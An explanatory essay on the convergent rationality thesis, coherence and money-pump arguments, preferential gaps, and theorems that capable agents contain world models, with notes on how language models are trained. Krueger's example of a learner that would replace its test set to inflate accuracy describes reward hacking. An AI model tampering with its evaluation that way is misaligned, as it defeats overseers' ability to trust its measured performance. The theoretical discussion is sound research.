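# Whether intelligence converges on general rational agency, and whether imitating human text shows general intelligence

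## The two questions and the terms they use

Whether intelligence converges on rational agency is an open question in the theory of artificial intelligence, and economists, biologists and philosophers have also worked on it. Some researchers expect all sufficiently capable systems to become roughly alike, as planners with stable preferences that choose actions for their consequences. Others think capable minds could take many forms, some very unlike ours, and that such minds could develop from simpler systems and keep those forms. For a long time, researchers had little evidence on the question because human minds were the only highly capable ones they could examine.

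Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have changed that. They have also raised the imitation question. Developers begin by training these networks to continue text that people have written, so a network that produces a correct proof or a sensible plan might be reasoning, or it might be imitating what people write when they reason. The convergence and imitation questions use the same few terms, and some of the disagreement comes from people using those terms differently.

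### Intelligence, rationality and goals

No definition of intelligence is accepted by everyone. A useful starting point comes from the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), whose *Universal Intelligence* summarises the definitions psychologists had offered as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good the current situation is. The agent responds with an action, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is the best guess and is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, "two" is better, and an intelligent player would notice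 this after some rounds and switch.

"General" refers to how wide the range is. Legg and Hutter illustrate this by comparing Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

This definition includes a goal, so a careless reader could take it as settling half the convergence question before examining any system. Legg and Hutter grant that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having an objective, but they set that case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. It is safer here to read the definition as describing what a system can do when given a task, and to leave open whether the system has goals of its own.

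The idea of a rational agent comes from decision theory, the study of choice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper that argues for building AI without goals, gives the standard version. A rational agent acts as though it had beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and preferences, in the form of numbers called utilities, and as though it always took the action with the highest expected utility. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

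EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose someone values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so a rational agent carries it. If the chance is 10 per cent, leaving it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it. The agent need not actually calculate this, which is why the definition includes the words "as though". But its choices must be consistent, meaning that one set of probabilities and one set of utilities must fit them all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* still counts real actors as agents, though they are only approximately consistent.

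Goal-directedness is a weaker property. A goal-directed system reliably steers towards certain outcomes when circumstances change, though systems can do this to different degrees. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) uses a thermostat to show how limited the steering can be. If someone opens a window in winter, the heating runs for longer and the room stays warm. But if the thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of the heater, it will keep chilling the room, because it runs the air conditioner more whenever the temperature falls. A person in the room would notice and unplug it.

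Someone or something can have one of these properties without another. A commuter may get to work through rail strikes and closed roads, by bus or by bicycle, and still prefer Thai food to Italian, Italian to Indian, and Indian to Thai. The commuter is goal-directed but not a rational agent when choosing food, because no assignment of numbers to the three cuisines can match those preferences. A noughts-and-crosses program that never loses is rational without being general, since its choices fit a consistent preference for winning over drawing and drawing over losing, but it can do nothing except play that game. A good reference librarian answers questions on tax law, beekeeping and the Thirty Years War without trying to influence what the reader does next, and in that role is general but hardly goal-directed.

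Ability and goal-directedness are also easy to confuse in testing. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to inferring goal-directedness from task performance, because a poor result may only reflect a lack of skill. It instead measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. By this measure, a student who can do algebra but hands in a blank page shows little goal-directedness. Most of the language models in the study did not fully use their abilities.

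### Krueger's thesis and Sloman's space

The phrase "convergent rationality" comes from *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a forum post by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2019). He wanted a name for an assumption that he thought lay under many disagreements about AI risk. The convergent rationality thesis is that systems become more rational and more agent-like as they become more capable.

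Krueger's example is a supervised learner, a program that learns from labelled examples and is scored on its accuracy on a set of test cases. Suppose it sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and some are too blurred for anyone to tell which they show. Skill at sorting cannot bring its accuracy to 100 per cent, but replacing the test set with photographs of cats and always answering "cat" would. A system that chose its actions for their effect on accuracy would therefore replace the test set if it had the chance. In Krueger's experience, ordinary supervised learners do not do this even when they could.

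One can say that the learner leaves its test data alone out of ignorance or indifference, since it adjusts only its guesses. Krueger points out that one can equally call this a failure of rationality, a blind spot built into the learner's design. On a strong version of the thesis, a learner with enough capacity, under enough pressure to improve its score, would overcome the blind spot and begin to tamper with the test data. Krueger suspected that this strong version was wrong.

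Krueger also thought people were overstating the thesis. When Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, drafted a summary saying that AI systems "must" become more rational as they become more capable, Krueger replied that the word was too strong. He preferred to say that unbounded increases in capability drive an unbounded increase in rationality. This is a claim about a trend, so one capable system with no aims does not refute it. That is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test, and Krueger conceded in the same exchange that it was not yet specific enough for anyone to agree or disagree with.

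In the same exchange, Krueger distinguished the thesis from the prediction that people will deliberately build goal-directed agents because they are useful. He thought deliberate building was the larger source of risk. Shah considered deliberate building the real argument, and gave Google Maps as an example of a system that people could build without goals and to which the thesis would not apply. Krueger also treated goal-directedness as only one component of rationality. A learner that can consider only a narrow set of hypotheses about the world may pursue its goal very competently without being highly rational. If the thesis holds, such a learner would tend to widen that set, given enough computing power and experience.

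The contrary picture goes back to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who wrote in 1984 of "the space of possible minds". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in this space the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every kind of artificial mind that people might build. Human minds would occupy a small part of this space.

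Krueger's thesis and Sloman's space are logically compatible, because minds could start anywhere in the space and still move into the same region as they become more capable. The thesis conflicts only with the further claim that a highly capable mind can stay far from that region. Being able to imagine such a mind does not show that it would be stable.

### How a language model is made

Developers start with a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, plus books, code and academic papers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a series of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might put 8 per cent on "participants", 6 per cent on "women" and 5 per cent on "men", and spread the rest over thousands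 of other tokens. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable next time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The quantity that goes down in training is average surprise, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. If "participants" was correct, a probability of 8 per cent means a surprise of about 2.5, and 50 per cent would have meant 0.7. Levine shows that the average splits into two parts:

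average surprise = entropy of human writing + KL(human writing ‖ model)

The entropy is the unpredictability of human writing itself, which no model can remove. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two match. A language model therefore imitates in the exact sense that it gets the best possible score by matching the human distribution perfectly.

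The training objective defines success but not how the network achieves it, so a network trained to imitate text need not work by copying. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the example of a document that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution. They argue that a network has to understand the procedure for multiplying multi-digit numbers to continue the document correctly. But a particular network may have learned either the procedure or a patchwork of shortcuts that usually gives the right digits, and only further investigation can show which.

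A network at the end of this stage is a base model, which continues documents. If a user gives it an instruction, it may treat the instruction as the opening of a document and write more text like it instead of answering.

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on instructions paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but the text is more carefully chosen. According to Barolo, early systems such as OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations, all written by human annotators, while current systems often use millions, including some written by machines.

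In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the network produces its own answers, each answer is scored, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. In a newer variety, the score comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the basis of modern reasoning models. The change matters for both questions because this training rewards answers for scoring well, not for matching what a person would have written, so it can reward answers that no person ever wrote.

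AI developers now use "agent" to mean such a network inside software that gives it tools, memory and a task. Asked about today's weather in Vienna, a chat model on its own can only make something up or decline to answer. A model with tools can write a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the network continues from there. By repeating these steps with searches, code and files, the system can work through a long job. The word "agent" can mislead, because an agent in this sense need not be a rational agent.

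Claims that hold for one of these systems can fail for another. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues that language models are intelligent, but in *The Mimicry Trap* he makes his strongest claims only for agents and other deployed systems, weaker ones for chat models, and very few for base models. He says that a base model has no goals of its own, a chat model shows goal-shaped behaviour that its later training and instructions impose, and an agent with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals by itself.

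*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* draws the line in much the same place, using the criterion that a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained only to match the observed frequencies has no such preference, but it gains one if training counts one class double. By that standard a model of human text has no goal, though fine-tuning and human feedback typically give it one. However, if the prompt describes someone with a goal, a base model will write roughly what a person with that goal would have written. With suitable software around it, even a base model can then drive goal-directed behaviour.

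### Where the questions meet

The text predictor is therefore a good candidate for an intelligence without the organisation of a rational agent. It is trained to predict accurately, and its predictions don't change the text it is predicting. If such a network is generally intelligent, general intelligence need not begin with rational agency, and people who expect broad competence and planning to arrive together must explain a counterexample. If it only imitates, it is little evidence for or against convergence, because a system that isn't intelligent can't show whether intelligence leads to rational agency.

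Language models are imperfect evidence that a system can be general without being an agent, partly because people with goals wrote the text they learn from. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write a believable next line, the network has to keep track of what David wants. A network might owe much of its generality to having modelled goal-directed people. It would then be general without being an agent, but only because agents wrote its training text. Marks and colleagues leave open where a chat model's goal-directedness is located. It could lie wholly in the character that the network plays, with the network as a neutral simulator underneath, or later training could have given the network aims of its own.

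The other difficulty is that the systems people use are not base models. When a model that has been through reinforcement learning solves a hard problem, the ability may come from the text-prediction stage or from the later one. It bears on whether generality can come without training for outcomes only if it comes from the text-prediction stage. Similarly, if each new generation of models behaves more like a rational agent, the cause might be growing capability, as Krueger's thesis holds, or it might be that developers are training harder for outcomes, an explanation Krueger wanted to keep separate from his thesis. Comparing a base model with the chat model built from it is one of the more direct ways to distinguish these causes, because the two share the same first stage of training.

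## Whether inconsistent preferences must lose

The oldest argument for convergence makes no assumption about how anyone builds or trains a system. The argument is that if an agent's choices do not fit expected-utility maximisation, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with less of something it values and no more of anything else. A capable agent would notice these losses and change how it chooses. If it didn't, its designers might correct it, or less wasteful agents would outcompete it. So capable agents should end up acting as expected-utility maximisers, wherever they began.

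Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that systems able to improve themselves will tend to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour, unless designers deliberately counteract the tendency. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the case for general readers, most fully in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). People in the field call these coherence arguments. They are attractive because they seem to require almost no information about the agent, so they would apply to an alien or a company as well as a computer program.

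### The theorem behind the argument

The mathematics comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked on it in the 1940s. Their agent chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one entry. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds two lotteries impossible to compare.
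- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C may be. The same goes for any other odds.

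If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, then, in the form in which Levine states the theorem, there is a function u that assigns a number to every outcome ω, and the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω) × u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) × u(ω)

Each side is an expected utility. The preferences determine the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

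To see where the utilities come from, suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a quince. Give the apple a utility of 1 and the quince 0. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between an apple and a quince exactly as good as getting a pear for sure. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the apple, the pear's utility is 0.7. By independence, we can replace the pear with that gamble in any larger lottery. An even chance of a pear or a quince then becomes a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent chance of an apple, and 0.35 is also that lottery's expected utility. Every lottery over the three fruits reduces to a single chance of an apple in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

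The converse also holds, so if an agent breaks even one axiom, no utility function on those outcomes fits its preferences. But the theorem does not deal with trades, rivals or losses, and it gives no reason to expect any real agent to satisfy the axioms. Coherence arguments use money pumps to supply that reason.

### How a money pump works

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for an academic. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up for a title. Each preference is understandable, but together they form a cycle.

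Suppose she holds contract A and has 10 dollars in her purse, and the dean charges 1 dollar for each swap.

| Swap | She gives up | She receives | Dollars left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 9 |
| 2 | C | B | 8 |
| 3 | B | A | 7 |

She is back where she started and 3 dollars poorer, though each time she preferred what she bought to what she had. After nine swaps she has contract A and 1 dollar, which she will pay for another swap. (In the book, the dean charges $20 per swap.) The example assumes that anyone who really prefers one thing to another would pay at least a small amount to get it.

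She can escape the money pump by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. At the last one, holding B, she would pay for A. So if she accepts the second offer, she will end up with A and be 3 dollars down, and if she refuses it, she will keep C and be only 1 dollar down. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and paying a dollar for C, and she pays. She makes only that one payment, and gets something she prefers for it. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard version of the argument.

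His improved version puts the payment first. The dean begins by offering to let her keep contract A for a dollar and end the meeting. If she refuses, the dean will offer B for A, free, and end the meeting if she accepts. If she refuses that too, the dean will offer C for A. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C. Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would take B. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore means ending up with B. She prefers A minus a dollar to B, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she pays because she foresees that she wouldn't refuse them all. With more steps of the same kind, Gustafsson raises the payment above $1,000,000, provided that adding the same small sum to every option doesn't change her preferences.

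Inconsistent preferences can lead to losses even without a cycle. In Yudkowsky's essay, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Whatever an orange is worth to her, she would have done better not to trade, because she has lost three apples and gained no oranges. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. Inconsistent beliefs can lose money in the same way. Someone who gives heads a 60 per cent chance and tails a 70 per cent chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on tails. The two tickets cost $1.30 and pay exactly $1 however the coin lands.

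### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The academic could also defend herself by insisting that contract A after a round of bargaining is a different outcome from contract A without it, and that she wants the bargaining. Her choices would then form no cycle, since she never returned to where she began. Gustafsson replies that if every difference between outcomes could count, no sequence of choices would ever break a rule of rationality. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person may prefer one to the other.

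That answer may do for a theory of how people ought to choose. It is less help in predicting a machine, because a machine might care about differences that no sensible person would. In 2018 Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed how far this goes. Take any agent at all, and let its policy be the rule that fixes what it does after each possible history of the world so far. Now define

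U(history, action) = 1 if the policy takes that action after that history, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so it perfectly maximises U. The same construction works for a chess champion and for a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then learning that a future AI will be an expected-utility maximiser doesn't rule out any behaviour.

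In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales gives the more lifelike case of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent appears to have been money-pumped. But its choices also fit an agent that wanted a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, and got what it wanted each time.

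Shah argued that the theorem does not let one infer goal-directedness from intelligence alone, which leaves open the possibility that people will build goal-directed AI. The inference needs a further premise, that the agent cares about outcomes of some ordinary kind, and the theorem cannot supply it. Explicit results in this area do add such a premise. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, for instance, assumes that only the state of the world at one final time matters, so it does not cover an agent that wants a particular sequence of twitches.

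Ronny Fernandez thought Shah had missed something. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he proposed calling a system goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict it, and is far shorter and no less accurate than one that models the whole world and works out which action leads to exactly the consequences that the twitching will have. A chess program passes, because few people could trace its code by hand, but anyone who knows chess can try to predict its moves by asking what they would do to win.

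This change improves the concept by giving "maximiser" some content again, but it does not fix the inference. Shah answered that, for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something, and they have no reason to fear their laptops. The change also leaves open whether a highly capable system will be one that we predict best as a maximiser, which is the question the coherence argument was meant to settle.

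### A pressure on agents that already have preferences

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, agreed that Shah's logic was sound but thought people were drawing too much from it. She makes two points in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). The first is that we can infer very little about which behaviours are likely from the fact that none is strictly impossible for a maximiser.

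She also argues that an agent can look consistent from outside without being consistent inside. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happily sitting and talking. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Since neither car is moving, an observer could conclude that both couples want to stay still. But only the couple in conflict has a reason to change, and sooner or later their car will probably drive off.

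Her example of a machine is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership provided. One can invent a utility function that these choices maximise. But if the assistant is actually driven by liking gym access, better memberships and money, and weighs these differently from one decision to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

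Grace guesses that the change would lead towards goals, and not towards some exotic preference for particular histories, because repairs tend to be small. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring one exact sequence of red and blue purchases. It then wastes less and pushes more steadily in one direction. She compares the agent before the change to a company that goes through three chief executives, each of whom undoes the last one's work.

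In the discussion below Grace's essay, she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, meaning having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Both accepted that coherence arguments can help explain a move from weak goals to strong ones. Neither thought the arguments explain why an intelligent system would have weak goals in the first place, and Shah called that step relatively weak. He suspected that a very capable expert system might not care about anything, and questioned whether the language model GPT-3 did.

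The AI researcher Richard Ngo was less satisfied. He compared expected utility to health points in a computer game, which fall when a character takes damage and mean death at zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they resemble something real, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver "with the most health points" would learn nothing about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that such a number would greatly help a doctor decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but held that reasoning about how to design an AI is more like designing the liver. His complaint counts against Grace's argument. The pressure she describes acts on an agent's inner preferences, and she admits that it is not entirely clear what in a machine should count as a preference. Without some account of that, it is hard to say which systems are subject to the pressure.

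### Options an agent cannot rank

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied a premise of the argument so far, that an agent which breaks the axioms will lose something if it meets the wrong sequence of offers. His objection concerns completeness, which seems the most harmless of the four axioms.

Consider a student choosing between a place at a music conservatoire with a £100 bursary (A), the same place without the bursary (A-minus), and a place at medical school (B). The student prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between either of them and B. This differs from indifference, because a student who was indifferent between A-minus and B would prefer A to B for the extra £100. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

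A gap in preferences can apparently cost money. Suppose the student holds A and someone offers B in exchange. The student does not prefer A to B, so has no reason to refuse. Someone then offers A-minus in exchange for B, and again the student has no reason to refuse. After both trades, the student has the conservatoire place without the bursary, despite knowing from the beginning what the offers would be.

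The academic's preferences compelled her to pay the dean, but the student could have refused either offer without going against any preference. The student can therefore adopt a rule of never choosing an option less preferred than one already turned down. Having given up A, the student then refuses A-minus and keeps the place at medical school. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. It also never makes the agent act against a strict preference, provided that the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent would avoid any path that left it only with options worse than one it had given up. The rule doesn't help the academic, because her preferences are cyclic and so not transitive.

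If this is right, an arbitrarily capable agent can avoid every certain loss of this kind without being an expected-utility maximiser. This would also weaken the standard money-pump arguments for the other axioms, because they depend on completeness.

Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. He and Thornley disagree largely about whether an agent may base its choices on its past. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on a principle called decision-tree separability, which says that how good a choice is depends only on what can still happen, not on branches the agent has already passed. A student who gave up A for B and a student who held B all along face the same offer of A-minus, so the principle implies that the same choices are rational for both. Thornley's rule treats them differently. Gustafsson defends separability as a requirement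 of reason, and argues that the problems with sticking to past plans become clear once the approach is spelled out in detail. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that engineers will build, or training will produce, machines that ignore what they have turned down, because a program with a memory can follow Thornley's rule even if the rule is irrational.

Critics object, more practically, that such an agent looks from outside as if its preferences were complete. It trades A for B and then refuses A-minus, just as an agent that valued A and B equally would. If it has already faced most of the choices people could offer it, its memory will have filled the gaps in its preferences, and nobody will be able to tell it from an agent whose preferences are complete.

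This is true of a single history of choices but not across several. Suppose one copy of the agent starts with A. It may swap A for B and then refuse A-minus, and any complete ranking that fits those choices must put B above A-minus. A second copy that starts with B has turned nothing down, so it may accept A-minus, and a ranking that fits that choice must put A-minus at least level with B. Each copy's choices fit some complete ranking, but no single ranking fits both, and someone who had studied one copy would mispredict the other. The rejoinder therefore establishes less than the original argument was meant to. The agent fills the gaps in its preferences as it meets them, in an order that depends on chance, so a new agent of this type has no settled utility function to discover.

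### What immunity costs

Bales divides the argument into three premises: that money pumps support each of the four axioms, that highly capable AI will avoid exploitation, and that knowing an AI is a maximiser helps us predict it. He rejects all three as they stand. Shah's construction refutes the third, and Bales thinks one can rescue it only by adding substantive claims about which utility functions AIs are likely to have, perhaps based on how developers train them or on a tendency towards simple goals.

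Bales thinks the premise about the axioms fails at continuity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but dread C so much that it would not risk C for any chance of A, however high. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same to avoid a risk of one in a billion. That may be foolish, but each penny removes some risk of C, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson, too, claims only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. This gap matters less than it might seem to, because some formal models of choice do without continuity, and a few do without completeness as well. Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for the purpose of modelling how an AI behaves, though he does not argue the point in detail.

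The case for convergence depends most on the premise that capable AI will avoid exploitation. Levine (2026) still gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as a reason to expect agents that resemble maximisers. Bales challenges the premise with the example of company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle, although each member's preferences are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards still vote by majority, so either nobody exploits the cycles or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

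Bales suspects that the same would hold for AI. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods in question. Someone in that position usually has easier methods, such as lying, threatening or knowing more about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Consistency also takes effort that could go into, say, understanding markets. Exact maximisation over a detailed picture of the world is beyond any feasible computer. Yudkowsky had already conceded this, but added that we might be unable to see the remaining inconsistencies in a machine much cleverer than we are. Bales accepts that a system could still approximate a maximiser, though this too would take effort.

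He adds that becoming consistent has a less obvious drawback. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To make the successor consistent, it must drop one of the three preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which its maker considers a change for the worse. An inconsistent agent may therefore have reasons not to remove the inconsistency.

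These considerations are only suggestive, as Bales says of several of them. Boards differ from minds, and a machine that trades thousands of times a second with strangers who can read its code might be exploited daily. Bales does defend the claim that the threat of exploitation pushes AI to approximate a maximiser more closely, chiefly in situations it is likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk.

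Nobody has worked out how strong the pressure toward consistency is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote after her exchange with Shah, lists the conditions under which an agent would make its preferences consistent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a relation among thousands of preferences. The likely loss must be big enough to bother about. The prospect of loss must lead the agent to become consistent, though it could equally conclude that the losing trades were fine because it liked each of them. It must also be able to change its own preferences. According to the page, the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

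Humans are the best-known example of capable agents whose preferences have stayed inconsistent despite pressure to become consistent. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a gamble that offers an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. This combination, known as the Allais paradox, violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both sides. Grace cites the paradox as a sign that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make us consistent. She also warns that this is limited evidence, since computers have quickly done things that took evolution a very long time.

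The argument applies to the language models of the previous section only if, first of all, they have preferences that a bad trade could frustrate. A base model favours no outcome over another, so it faces no pressure towards consistency, however capable it becomes. For a chat model or an agent that has acquired preferences in later training, the argument does predict a drift towards consistency, and researchers can check for one by measuring the choices of successive models.

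## What theorems say a competent agent must contain

Coherence arguments apply only to systems that already have preferences. Theorists can instead assume that a system does well at a wide range of tasks, without assuming anything about its preferences, and try to prove what it must contain. If such a proof succeeds, capable systems must be alike in at least that respect, whoever built them. Most results of this kind concern world models, meaning internal information sufficient to predict how the environment responds to actions.

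### Regulators and robots

An early attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered regulators such as an airport control tower, which must handle snow and mechanical emergencies. They defined successful regulation as making outcomes as predictable as possible (minimizing their entropy).

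Their proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, with different outcomes. That regulator could make the outcomes more predictable by using one response more often and the other less, so it is not the best possible regulator. In the best regulator, all the responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, so it could drop all but one of them without loss. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping". They concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

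This result, the good regulator theorem, proves less than its name suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the fixed response may be the same for every event. If opening one valve keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees in any weather, the best regulator leaves that valve open and contains no information about the weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good outcomes, since the outcomes would be perfectly predictable if a control tower made every plane crash.

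The roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He proposed that the world is its own best model, since a robot can sense its surroundings whenever it needs to. He thought all intelligent behaviour could come from loops of sensing and responding, without any explicit internal description. He was arguing against the assumption, then common in AI, that a system needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies and tracks each thing. According to the historical review *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), he later remarked that people often criticised the paper for advocating "absolutely no representation".

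Richens and colleagues concede that engineering has largely supported Brooks's view. Many successful agents are "model-free", meaning that they learn what to do without separately learning to predict what will happen. It was unclear whether such agents learn a model of their environment anyway.

### Reading a world model from an agent's bets

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that sufficiently general agents contain a world model. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. A world model in this setting is a list of estimates of all the transition probabilities.

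The simplest goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals in a fixed order, and a goal can also allow a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

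The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. An agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve every goal up to depth n at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. This condition assumes competence, but none of the rationality axioms behind coherence arguments.

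The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. Its goal is either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. It returns to the door after each push and has no time limit, so a competent robot will complete all ten pushes, and the only decision that affects its chances is which arm to raise.

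| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The best robot raises its right arm for every k up to 6, and its left arm from 7 upwards. Dividing 7 by the number of pushes, ten, gives 0.7, the probability that the door opens. The robot's first movement for each k is enough to work this out, so it doesn't have to report a probability or even push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

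A less competent robot may choose the worse bet when the two are close. With δ = 0.1, it can do so only if the worse bet is at least 90 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. The bets are not that close at 6 or 7, so the robot still switches at the same point as before. With δ = 0.5, the robot might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

More pushes give a finer estimate. The general bound is

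|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push uses two subgoals and the raised arm uses one, so fifty pushes make a goal of depth n = 101. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at that depth and about 0.02 at n = 1,001. The square root appears because the number of successes in m tries typically varies by about √(mP(1 − P)), which grows more slowly than m.

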